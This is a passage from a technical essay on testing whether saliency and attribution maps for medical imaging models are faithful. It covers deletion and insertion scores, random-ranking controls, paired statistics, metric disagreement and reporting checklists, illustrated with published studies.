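The easiest check is to run the model on an input whose entire content has been replaced. If a plain grey image gets a pneumothorax probability of 0.93, the model is treating the replacement as evidence. Picard and colleagues found that ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to most of the replacements they checked. A confident "healthy" prediction is also a warning, but it is easier to overlook because it seems reasonable for an image without a lesion.

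The tester should also record the probabilities of all classes, not only the target score. When deletion removes real evidence, the lost probability should move to diagnoses that fit what remains of each scan. If it moves to the same class in every patient after a few steps, as probably happened with the black patches on breast MRI, the replacement is causing the shift. An insertion curve that stays flat for most of the test and then jumps is also suspicious, because the network may be unable to use any evidence until the image resembles its training data.

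A direct check for a retraining test, used by Rong and colleagues, is to train a small classifier on the masks alone. If it predicts the diagnosis better than guessing would, the shape of the holes contains information about the diagnosis.

A tester with access to the model's internal activations can also measure when the altered scans become unfamiliar to the model. The tester first uses the activations to compute the distance from each of a few hundred intact test scans to its nearest training scan, and notes the value that 95% of these distances stay below. The tester then computes the same distance for the altered scans at every step of the deletion test. If they typically pass that limit after 15% of the patches are removed, the part of the curve up to that point is the most trustworthy, and the report should give its area separately from the full deletion score.

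## Controls and statistics that show whether a score means anything

A good map and a useless one can both get a deletion score of 0.80, because the score also depends on the model's confidence on the original image, its output once the whole image has been deleted, and how the tester chose to replace deleted pixels. To interpret the score, the tester needs to compare it with the score of a map known to be uninformative, on the same images and with the same settings.

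### Maps that ought to fail

The most important control is a random ranking. Sarpong and Commey include it in their description of the test, where a faithful map changes the output faster than a random order does. A single random order can score well by chance, so the tester should average the results of several for each image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) used 100.

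The random order used as a control should remove pieces of the same shape as the explanation map does, because solid holes and scattered specks affect a network differently. The tester can shuffle blocks the size of the map's cells or use another patient's map, which has a realistic shape but was made for a different image.

Another control is a map that ignores the model, such as the output of an edge detector or a map that is brightest at the centre of the image. Radiographers usually centre the organ of interest, so a centre map may well cover the lesion. If an attribution method can't score better than the centre map, its good score may only reflect where lesions tend to appear in a scan.

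The tester can also scramble the network's learned weights, compute a map from the scrambled network, and run the deletion test with that map on the original network. If the scrambled map scores as well as the real one, the score does not depend on what the network learned. Researchers more often compare the two maps directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, uses the average rank correlation between them on 100 images. An older variant, which *Back to the Baseline* describes, is to train the network on random labels. A map can pass these checks and still be wrong, because it may change with the weights without describing what they do.

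The last control is the fully emptied input described earlier, which takes a single model run.

Random rankings sometimes score higher than attribution methods, so a method's score can be misleading without a random control. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) applied the softmax information curve, an insertion-type test that starts from a blurred image, to more than 1,300 brain MRI samples. A random mask scored 0.705, while the best attribution method, Score-CAM, scored 0.579. On chest X-rays, the random mask scored 0.683, higher than five of seven methods.

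The researchers suggest that the random mask may have kept critical regions by chance, but luck should average out over 1,300 samples. A more likely reason is that scattered pixels restore a coarse version of the whole image, which the network can recognise more easily than one sharp patch in a blur. If so, the test is flawed, and we can conclude little about the maps from their losing to the random mask.

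### A kidney-stone detector with a random control

In *StoneXAI-Net*, Karthick and Chowdhary (2026) trained a network to recognise kidney stones on CT slices, then scored six explanation maps and a random ranking. Their consensus map averages Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM and suppresses pixels where the three disagree. The table also lists each map's improvement over the random ranking.

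| Map | Deletion score | Improvement | Insertion score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.947 | – | 0.691 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.796 | 0.151 | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.802 | 0.145 | 0.716 | 0.025 |
| Score-CAM | 0.790 | 0.157 | 0.721 | 0.030 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.791 | 0.156 | 0.717 | 0.026 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.883 | 0.064 | 0.835 | 0.144 |
| Consensus | 0.786 | 0.161 | 0.971 | 0.280 |

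Compared with a random ranking, Grad-CAM did better on deletion than on insertion, although its deletion score of 0.796 looks poor on its own and its insertion score of 0.715 looks decent. Removing the regions it ranks highest lowered the probability clearly more than removing random regions did, but restoring them brought the probability back hardly any sooner than restoring random ones.

The deletion result still doesn't show that Grad-CAM found the stones. For this type of network and slice size, a Grad-CAM map has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The map's brightest point came within 15 pixels of the reference region in only 20% of cases. Removing whole cells may simply disturb the network more than removing scattered pixels. Deleting 32 by 32 blocks in random order would help test this.

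Random deletion and random insertion should give the same average score if both use the same replacement and complete curves, as they did in the four-region example. In Karthick and Chowdhary's study, the averages are 0.947 for deletion and 0.691 for insertion, so the two tests must have differed in their replacement, their stopping point or their images. Karthick and Chowdhary don't state the replacement.

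If the deletion curve ran to the end, a score of 0.947 means that the network kept a high probability while most of the slice disappeared. One possible cause is that random removal can leave small bright spots, which look like kidney stones on CT. Another is that the network predicts the target class even for an empty slice, which could be checked by running it on one.

The consensus map's insertion score of 0.971 is hard to explain, because the three maps it combines score between 0.716 and 0.721, and averaging similar maps rarely produces such a jump. The system also has steps that search for bright spots near the kidneys and exclude bone. If the scored map went through those steps, a bright-spot detector that ignores the network might score equally well, so it should be added as a control. But the share of the consensus map that fell on the reference region was 0.045, hardly more than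 the 0.039 to 0.043 of the single maps. Such a small difference would be unexpected if the map were confined to bright spots.

Karthick and Chowdhary used 1,000 bootstrap resamples to calculate an interval of 0.967 to 0.979 for the classifier's accuracy. They reported no interval for the explanation scores and did not say how many images they used to compute them. The four single class activation maps differ by at most 0.012 on deletion and 0.006 on insertion, which does not justify ranking them.

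### Twenty retinal photographs

In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026) trained a network to sort retinal photographs into four classes. They assessed its accuracy carefully, with repeated training runs, paired tests and images from other sources. Their deletion and insertion tests were much less thorough, with only 20 test images, five per class, and no random ranking for comparison.

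| Class | Reported ratio of insertion to deletion | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 1.66 | 0.446 ± 0.100 | 0.331 ± 0.176 |
| Normal | 1.09 | 0.547 ± 0.039 | 0.507 ± 0.052 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1.17 | 0.578 ± 0.035 | 0.518 ± 0.130 |
| Cataract | 0.97 | 0.618 ± 0.017 | 0.640 ± 0.009 |

Glaucoma has the lowest deletion score and the highest ratio. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy suggest that the network's glaucoma decisions depend on a compact, correctly located region, but caution that the subset is small. They don't define the ± values. If these are standard deviations across five images, a 95% interval for the difference in deletion score between glaucoma and normal runs from about −0.04 to 0.39, so the difference could be zero.

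The ratio of 1.66 is also sensitive to outliers. Dividing the two average scores gives 0.446 / 0.331 = 1.35, so the published figure is probably an average of five separate ratios, which a single image with a very low deletion score can dominate.

More images wouldn't fix the comparison between classes. Glaucoma has the lowest score on both tests, which is good for deletion and bad for insertion. The fainter X-ray in the earlier example produced the same pattern only because the model was less confident. Low confidence may also explain the glaucoma scores, since the network performed worst on that class, detecting 84% of cases. Rescaling each curve and testing a random ranking for each class would show how much of the difference comes from the maps.

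For cataract, the deletion score is higher than the insertion score, and both are close to 0.716, the highest probability that the network gave to any class on the test set. The cataract probability therefore can't have changed much, whatever the testers removed. A cataract clouds the lens and makes the photograph dull and blurred, so the network may well classify a blurred or emptied photograph as cataract. If so, replacing parts of the photograph makes it look more like cataract, and no map could score well.

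### Paired differences and intervals

Scores often vary more between patients than between maps, so the tester should compare maps within each image. For image $j$, the gain on the deletion test is

$$g_j = \bar D_j^{\,\text{random}} - D_j^{\,\text{map}}$$

where $D_j^{\,\text{map}}$ is the map's deletion score and $\bar D_j^{\,\text{random}}$ is the average over several random orders of the same image. For insertion, the subtraction goes the other way, so that a positive gain is always good. Two attribution methods can be compared in the same way, with the second method's score in place of the random one.

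Suppose a map's deletion scores on X-rays from five patients are 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, and the random ranking's scores are 0.25, 0.42, 0.55, 0.73 and 0.85. Comparing them as two unrelated groups gives an average difference of 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.41. Subtracting the map's score from the random ranking's for each patient gives gains of 0.05, 0.07, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.05. These also average 0.06, but the 95% interval is only 0.04 to 0.08.

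Several images from one patient don't count as independent cases. If each of $P$ patients contributes $m$ slices, and the gains of two slices from the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the slices carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Pm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 40 patients, 25 slices each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 slices are worth about 77. An interval that treats them as 1,000 will be far too narrow.

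Bootstrapping by patient accounts for the correlation between images from the same patient. The tester draws patients at random with replacement until the sample has as many patients as the original, includes all the images of each patient drawn, and computes the average gain. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the confidence interval. This method requires patient identifiers. Neither the kidney-stone study nor the retinal study had a complete set, so even a bootstrap over their images could have understated the uncertainty.

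A pilot run helps to choose the number of patients by estimating the standard deviation $s$ of the gains. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus $h$, the test needs roughly $(1.96\,s/h)^2$ patients with one image each. For $s = 0.15$ and $h = 0.02$, that is about 216 patients.

The interval covers only the variation due to which patients entered the test set. Measuring the effect of using a different replacement or retraining the same network requires separate repeats. A study that compares seven maps makes 21 pairwise comparisons, and if all the maps were equally good, about one comparison would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

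### The cases that go into the average

An average over all test images mostly reflects the images that the model gets right. Suppose a map's average gain over a random ranking is 0.20 on 90 correct predictions and −0.05 on 10 wrong ones. The overall gain is 0.175, which looks good even though the map does worse than random on the wrong predictions. A clinician who opens the heatmap because a prediction seems odd will disproportionately see those cases.

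The kidney-stone classifier missed stones on 63 of 3,364 slices and raised false alarms on another 26. Those 89 errors hardly affect an average over the whole set, but there are enough of them to analyze separately, preferably with misses and false alarms in different groups.

Some testers include only confident, correct predictions, because the curves for these predictions start high and have room to fall. This is reasonable for checking that the software works, but it is misleading as evidence about clinical use, because shortcuts, unfamiliar scanners and borderline disease produce many of the uncertain and wrong predictions that this selection leaves out.

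The retinal network detected every case of diabetic retinopathy in its own test set, but only 39.6% on 457 images from another database, even after colour correction. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy ran their deletion and insertion tests on internal images, so the network had classified all five retinopathy images in the sample correctly. Their scores can't show what the maps would have marked on the roughly 60% that the network missed in the other database.

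A model's confidence can change which explanation methods seem to work. Tomsett and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, a test in which the output should stay high. Two methods that produce negative attributions did worse than random removal, but they did better than random when the researchers kept only about 1,600 less confident predictions. The network had classified 59% of the test images with a confidence of about 0.99 or more, so these images had dominated the average.

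Scores can also vary by class. In the same study, images of frogs generally scored better than other classes when the top-ranked pixels were removed first, and worse when the lowest-ranked were removed first. Results for each diagnosis, each with its own random control, are therefore worth reporting even when the tester wants a single overall score.

### Scores that methods and models can aim for

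Some attribution methods, such as RISE, have an advantage because they resemble the test. Occlusion with a grey square is the same operation as the first step of a deletion test with grey patches, so its top-ranked patch is always the best first removal. The result is still informative because later steps remove several patches together, and the ranking may fail there. But beating Grad-CAM on that test doesn't show that occlusion would also win with blur or larger patches.

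Newer methods explicitly optimise the scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the difference between the insertion and deletion areas, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce importance rankings, then refines them for each image. Such maps may be very useful for finding which few regions can sustain a prediction, but their scores on the same test mainly show that the optimiser worked. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reduces this problem by evaluating with two replacements and adding the randomised-weights check.

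*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly and then examines the network's hidden computation, because a partly restored image might produce the original probability through different internal steps. No output score can reveal this difference. A high insertion score shows that the retained pixels are sufficient along the tested sequence of images, but not that the network used them in the same way on the intact scan.

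Developers can also change the model instead of the map. Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tune a classifier so that existing attribution methods get better scores on it. Ranking pixels involves abrupt cut-offs, which gradient-based training can't handle, so they replace each cut-off with a gradual one. A pixel with attribution $\phi$ keeps the share

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-T(\phi-t)}}$$

of its original value and takes the rest from the replacement. Here $t$ is the threshold for the current step, and a larger $T$ makes the transition sharper. The training then minimises

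$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{insertion}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{deletion}} + \lambda_3\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

where the two middle terms penalise poor insertion and deletion scores, the last one keeps the attributions from growing without limit, and the $\lambda$ values set the balance.

Both scores improved on all the image and tabular datasets tested, and accuracy stayed high. The new model may be easier to explain, which would be useful to a hospital. But it was also trained on half-emptied images with one particular replacement, so it may have learned to respond to the test itself. A buyer should ask for results with a replacement not used in training. The fine-tuned model's scores also don't measure the quality of the earlier version's maps.

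The simplest way to game the test needs no training and consists of trying several versions, then publishing the one that favours a preferred method. Four replacements, three step sizes and two target scores give 24 versions, and a mediocre method may well win one of them. Fixing the settings in a dated protocol before computing any map removes the temptation, and publishing the results of all the versions lets readers judge how much the choice mattered.

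The kidney-stone study has a related circularity. Its class activation maps helped to produce the reference regions, so agreement between the two proves little. Karthick and Chowdhary acknowledge this, so they used Integrated Gradients as an independent check. Deletion and insertion scores avoid this problem because they don't use a reference region.

### Testing the tests

Tomsett and colleagues were among the first to ask whether such scores are reliable in the sense psychologists use for questionnaires. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. In each photograph, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, using either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

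The edge detector, which uses no information about the network, was among the best methods when the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first. It gives low values to flat areas such as sky, and replacing those with an average colour removes little that the network uses. When the top-ranked pixels were replaced first, Gradient × Input performed best with the average colour and SHAP performed best with random colours.

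They also measured whether the methods came out in the same order on every image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings on different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

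The average scores still had very narrow intervals because there were 10,000 images. A hospital with results like these could be confident about which method is better on average and still have little idea which map is better for the next patient. The low alpha doesn't prove that the test is faulty, because different methods may work best on different images, whereas the comparison with questionnaires treats each image as another judge of the same thing.

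Tomsett and colleagues studied one small network and present the study as an illustration rather than a general verdict. Later researchers responded to the criticism by designing more consistent replacements, as in ROAD, and by checking their scores against maps with a known order of quality, as in F-Fidelity. Tomsett and colleagues also found that different metrics disagreed, which is still the subject of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

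*On the evaluation of deep learning interpretability methods for medical images* (Lamprou and colleagues, 2024) applied the known-answer approach to medical imaging. It compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on networks where only HiResCAM is faithful, in the sense that its values add up to the class score, apart from a constant.

For example, suppose a channel has two cells with activations of 3 and 1, and the network multiplies them by +1 and −1, so the class score is 3 − 1 = 2. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gets 3 and −1, which add up to the class score. Grad-CAM first averages the two gradients, which gives 0, so its map is blank.

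Lamprou and colleagues trained eight such networks on chest X-rays and on tissue and skin images. HiResCAM scored better in seven of the eight on the area over the perturbation curve, which is closely related to the deletion score. It scored better in all eight on Max-Sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the tester adds a little noise to the image. On a third metric, HAAS, 15 of the 16 sets of maps scored poorly, so it couldn't distinguish the methods.

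Seven out of eight is encouraging but not strong evidence. Random choices would favour HiResCAM at least seven times out of eight with a probability of 3.5%, and that figure assumes eight independent networks, whereas several shared a dataset. Lamprou and colleagues attribute the result to HiResCAM's finer, more localised maps. The metric may therefore have given higher scores to sharper maps, which here happened to be the more faithful ones. Testing a blurred HiResCAM map and an artificially sharpened Grad-CAM map would help to separate the effects of sharpness and faithfulness.

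Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, built a much larger set of known-answer tasks from about 45,000 brain scans. They trained networks to predict a measurement of one brain region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. A network can partly predict raw volumes from head size or from shrinkage elsewhere in the brain, so the researchers estimated the part of each measurement that other regions could predict, subtracted it, and used the remainder as the target.

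Removing the target region from the scans cut the share of variation that a network could predict to almost zero. The next check was how much of each explanation map lay inside that region. Grad-CAM often missed it, and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method for which Bach and colleagues used pixel flipping, marked large areas outside it. SmoothGrad did well throughout, including on tasks that combined two regions and on scattered white-matter lesions. The methods ranked in roughly the reverse order on ordinary photographs, so a method's success there is a poor guide to how it will perform on brain MRI.

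The known answer is less certain than it seems, because the subtraction makes the other regions relevant again. Two people with equally large caudate nuclei but different head sizes have different corrected values, so a network may need to use the rest of the brain to predict the corrected value well. Removing the caudate would still ruin the prediction, since the rest of the brain is useful only in combination with it. Some of the attribution outside the target could therefore be faithful. Siegel and colleagues discuss such context variables as a difficulty in real clinical data, but in these tasks they treat all attribution outside the target as an error of the attribution method.

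These networks would be good for testing deletion and insertion scores. A tester could compute the scores for every map and compare them with how well that map locates the target region. A useful score should rank SmoothGrad above Grad-CAM on the brain scans, both before and after the tester blurs the two maps to the same degree.

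## Choosing and reporting a metric when the scores disagree

A developer who tests several attribution methods will often find that one scores best on deletion, another on insertion and a third on a correlation metric. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues found such a split in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, which tested 11 methods on a single network, ResNet50, using a sample of ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided Integrated Gradients, which adapts the path from the reference image to the real one, had the best deletion score (0.038) but an insertion score of only 0.279. SmoothGrad came first on infidelity, a measure of how well the attribution values predict changes in the output.

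### Rankings across networks, organs and metrics

The benchmark covered ResNet50, a vision transformer and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. It used ImageNet and ten MedMNIST datasets of small medical images. The six metrics were insertion, deletion, infidelity, the two information curves described earlier, and the map's sensitivity to small changes in the image. Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods on each metric and averaged the ranks.

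SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet50 but near the bottom on the vision transformer, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP, although CLIP's image encoder is also a vision transformer. Rankings also changed with the type of image; on ResNet50, Grad-CAM's average rank worsened from 2.67 on photographs to 7.78 on CT.

On breast ultrasound with ResNet50, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score (0.411) and the worst insertion score (0.474), the reverse of its results on photographs. Most other methods scored above 0.8 on both tests, so the network probably stayed confident when most of the image was missing. A method that integrates along random directions, which the researchers included as a lower bound, came second on insertion. This part of the benchmark has only 156 test images and no random ranking to compare against, so it can't show which map is best.

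Averaging the ranks doesn't solve the problem. In the benchmark's detailed scores for ResNet50 on photographs, guided backpropagation has the best average rank, 3.83, although it came first on none of the six metrics. Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation as failing the checks with scrambled weights and with random labels. Grad-CAM's average of 4.50 combines three first places with a third, a tenth and an eleventh. Two of those first places are for the information curves, which have identical values throughout the published tables, so the average probably counts one metric twice. The main table gives Grad-CAM 2.67, not 4.50, for the same setting, which is another reason not to rely on small differences in rank. Sensitivity doesn't belong in a faithfulness average, because a map that was the same for every image would get a perfect score.

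*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on a network that estimates the risk of recurrence from PET and CT scans. The study used 163 test patients and 24 metrics, ten of them for faithfulness. Score-CAM had the best average faithfulness rank (4.5), just ahead of Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT (both 4.7). Ma and colleagues favour Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT because they also did well on plausibility.

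However, each method's rank varied greatly between the ten faithfulness metrics, with standard deviations from 3.5 to 5.0. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 13 would have a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the metrics agreed hardly more than they would by chance. The results table gives only averages for each group of metrics, so a hospital can't look up which method did best on deletion. The plausibility result also needs caution because the network's input was an average of the CT scan, the PET scan and the tumour outline, which may have favoured methods that multiply by the input values.

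The way a study averages its cases can also change the conclusion. In *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025) tested maps for a transformer that detects breast cancer metastases in small patches of lymph node slides. When they averaged within each slide first, RISE had the best insertion score, at 0.983. ViT-Shapley, a network trained to estimate Shapley values, scored 0.974 on insertion but had the best deletion score (0.187, against 0.229 for RISE).

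Both differences were highly significant when the researchers treated 17,343 patches as separate cases, but neither was significant when they treated the 38 slides as the cases. In the analysis by slide, three other methods also no longer clearly beat a random ranking on insertion. This analysis is more credible because patches from one slide aren't independent, but it used an unpaired test, and a paired test might have detected a difference.

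Averaging by slide gives every patient equal weight, while averaging by patch gives most weight to slides that contribute many patches. ViT-Shapley's deletion score was 0.187 by slide and 0.251 by patch, so two teams could publish different numbers for the same maps.

Some disagreements are too small to need an explanation. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps for breast MRI over the three classes, a different method came first on each of three metrics: deletion, insertion and the first 30% of deletion. The winners led the next method by 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001, far less than the confidence intervals.

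### Why sound metrics can disagree

The gap between Grad-CAM's two results on photographs is much too large to be noise. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue that metrics can disagree because they test different claims. In their account, each metric settles three things:

- which altered inputs the tester compares with the original;
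- which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- how the tester combines the responses into one number.

Deletion and insertion both average the responses but differ on the first two points. Faithfulness correlation differs from both tests on all three points. It removes random sets of features, regardless of rank, and correlates the drop in the target score with the sum of the removed features' attributions.

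Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Under two other accounts, scores disagree because people hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or because they measure the same quantity with error. Shanklin and colleagues prefer their own account because a map can be read in several ways. A red region could mean that the prediction needs the region, that the region is enough for the prediction, or that its effect is twice that of a paler one.

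Infidelity tests the last kind of claim. For an input $x$ with target score $f(x)$ and a list of attributions $\phi$,

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(\phi\cdot I - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\right]$$

where $I$ is a change that the tester subtracts from the input. The product $\phi\cdot I$ multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results, which gives the drop that the map predicts. The inner bracket is the drop that actually occurs. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over many changes, so zero is perfect.

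Shanklin and colleagues prove with a small example that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each give a different map the best score. In the example, a scan has four regions, A to D, each coded 1 if present and 0 if removed, and the model gives a probability of 1.00 for the intact scan. Removing A alone lowers the probability by 0.60, B by 0.15, C by 0.10 and D by 0.05. Removing C and D together lowers it by 0.95, because the model can largely make do with either one when the other is missing. In the table, infidelity is calculated by removing one region at a time, while the other two metrics use each map's top two regions.

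| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The first map exactly predicts the effect of each removal made alone, so its infidelity is zero. But it implies that removing C and D together lowers the probability by only 0.15. The third map gets the single removals wrong but identifies the pair needed for the prediction. The example contains no noise and no unfamiliar images, so measurement error can't explain the reversal.

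Infidelity also depends on the changes the tester chooses. Kowsar and colleagues added random noise instead of removing features. Sarpong and Commey explain that the map with the lowest possible infidelity is a kind of smoothed gradient. This might favour SmoothGrad, but it can't fully explain the results, because SmoothGrad scored best on ResNet50 and worst on CLIP.

Rescaling is another problem, because infidelity depends on the attribution values themselves. The benchmark rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the metrics. Rescaling the first map in the table this way raises its infidelity from 0 to 0.041, but its deletion and insertion scores would stay the same. The benchmark's infidelity results are therefore weak evidence about the original maps.

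### The case against relying on these metrics

Some researchers conclude that such metrics aren't fit for real use. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four of them, including infidelity and a close relative of deletion, on decision trees, whose reasoning is visible. They trained one tree on images of simple shapes against black backgrounds and another on similar shapes against textured backgrounds. For each of 2,000 validation images per tree, they built an explanation from the pixels the tree had used. A good metric should give this explanation a perfect score, but even the best of the four was 30% off.

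*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which concerns health applications, accepts only validated metrics, and none of the ten faithfulness metrics it considered had achieved perfect results. The one metric it recommends as reliable and practical measures robustness, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

The decision-tree experiment is less damaging to removal tests than it looks, because its perfect explanation uses a particular definition of importance. It marks every pixel on the tree's path as important and weights each one by how well its split sorted the training data. Suppose a split tests whether a pixel is dark, and the pixel is already black. The explanation marks the pixel because the tree used it, but replacing it with black changes nothing, so a removal test correctly shows no effect. Both results are correct, and they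 differ because of the replacement value and the definition of "important".

Metrics related to deletion also have no fixed perfect score, as Edin and colleagues showed. Still, the critics are right that a hospital shouldn't accept "faithfulness 0.8" as proof that an explanation is faithful. The account by Shanklin and colleagues doesn't justify a badly run test either, because a deletion score can match the claim exactly and still mostly reflect the model's response to black squares. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or a source of error, and in practice it can be both. A tester therefore has to justify the metric first and then show, with the controls described earlier, that it works on the model being tested. If an explanation scores clearly better than a suitable random ranking in deletion tests with two different replacements, that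 result can support a narrow claim, even if no metric measures faithfulness in general.

### Matching the metric to the claim

| Claim | Suitable test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs this region | Deletion; comprehensiveness for a fixed region | The target score falls no faster than under a random ranking |
| This region is enough | Insertion; sufficiency for a fixed region | The target score stays low with only this region present |
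| The rest of the image makes no difference | Altering only the unmarked features | The target score changes |
| The values are proportional to the effects | Faithfulness correlation; infidelity on the original values | Removing a region with twice the attribution doesn't have about twice the effect |
| A small removal would change the diagnosis | The smallest removal that changes the predicted class | Only a large removal changes it |

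*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used the last test, called Minimal Deletion Set, for its best-performing methods.

An auditor who suspects that a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains should start with deletion. A poor insertion score for the drain wouldn't rule this out, because the drain might matter only in combination with the outline of the chest. If a vendor claims that the highlighted nodule alone explains a cancer score, insertion is the better test because it checks whether the nodule is sufficient.

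Many heatmaps unintentionally imply that colour intensity is proportional to a region's importance. With a scale from pale yellow to dark red, a radiologist may compare shades to judge how much more important one region is than another. If a map does well on deletion but poorly on faithfulness correlation, the developer could show the top regions in a single colour instead.

The intended use can rule out an otherwise reasonable metric. Shanklin and colleagues show this with the notices US lenders send to rejected loan applicants. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.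 Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the risk by 4 points. If the credit-use figure was a typing error, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

A nurse who uses an explanation to look for mistyped lab values has the same need. The best test for this use replaces one value at a time and checks whether the explanation ranks the values that cause the largest drops first. The Shapley approach may be better for an explanation meant to divide an effect among interacting values.

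The choice of metric also depends on the form of the map. *NObSP* (2026) uses faithfulness correlation for tabular data but removes whole regions for class activation maps because their resolution is coarse. It reports several metrics and states the bias of each where relevant. A clinical study can do the same, provided it names one primary metric in advance.

### What another team needs to repeat the test

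Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps, and stress that it isn't an agreed standard. The first three items specify the question: the model and the exact output being explained; what counts as a feature and how the display transforms the values; and the reference input. The next four cover the method: what it means for a feature to be absent; the path or sampling scheme; the mathematical guarantees; and the random seeds and approximation error. The last three cover the evidence: a check that scrambles the model's weights or training labels; at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability; and the known weaknesses that apply. For biomedical work, they also recommend reporting several attribution methods side by side and involving domain experts in the evaluation.

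The checklist is a good guide to reporting a map, but it doesn't require enough detail to repeat a deletion or insertion test. One of its examples reports an insertion score of 0.74 without giving the replacement, the step size or the score for a random ranking. The table adds the missing details, with invented entries for a chest X-ray model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and primary metric | The pneumothorax score depends on the top-ranked patches; deletion, fixed in a protocol dated before the first run |
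| Model and target score | Version 2.1 as installed, with no retrained copy; pneumothorax probability |
| Map | Grad-CAM for the pneumothorax class, last convolutional layer, no rescaling; ties broken at random, seed 7 |
| Features and steps | 10 by 10 grid, one patch per step, full curve, trapezoidal rule |
| Replacement | Inpainted healthy tissue, three fills per gap; whole test repeated with blur |
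| Cases | 240 patients with one X-ray each; 180 correct flags and 60 false alarms, also reported separately |
| Controls | 100 random orders of the same patches; a centre map; a map from scrambled weights; probability of 0.04 for the emptied image |
| Result | Average gain over random ranking 0.11, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.13, bootstrapped by patient |
| Other metrics | Insertion and faithfulness correlation, including results that favour another map |
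| Known weaknesses | Inpainting may restore the general look of a bedside X-ray |

A report should give the name and version of any software package used, along with every setting, including those left at their defaults. Ma and colleagues and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues both used Quantus, a toolkit that implements many of these metrics, but its results depend on the settings, so its name alone isn't a sufficient description.

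It also helps to publish the target score at every step for every image, along with an anonymous patient number. Another team can then rescale the curves, stop them early, or average by patient instead of by image, without access to the model or the scans.

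## Whether the scores predict clinical relevance or usefulness

Deletion and insertion scores can replace doctors' judgements of a map only if maps with better scores also agree better with medical evidence or help people more. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (Medical Image Analysis, June 2026) checked how well seven automatic metrics agree with medical evidence. It applied eight attribution methods to brain MRI from UK Biobank and from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, across two prediction tasks and several network architectures.

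The researchers compared the metrics with three kinds of evidence. The first was voxel-based morphometry, which measures the amount of tissue at each point in the brain and finds the points where it varies with the disease or trait. The second used the volumes of whole brain regions in the same way, and the third was radiologists' judgements of the maps. Many widely used metrics had a negligible correlation with this evidence. The metrics often depended more on the network's architecture than on the quality of the explanation.

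The study's abstract names only one of the seven metrics, the one that did well, so it doesn't support a claim about deletion or insertion scores. The study's result on architecture does match what Edin and colleagues found for removal tests on text, where the best attainable score differed greatly between models.

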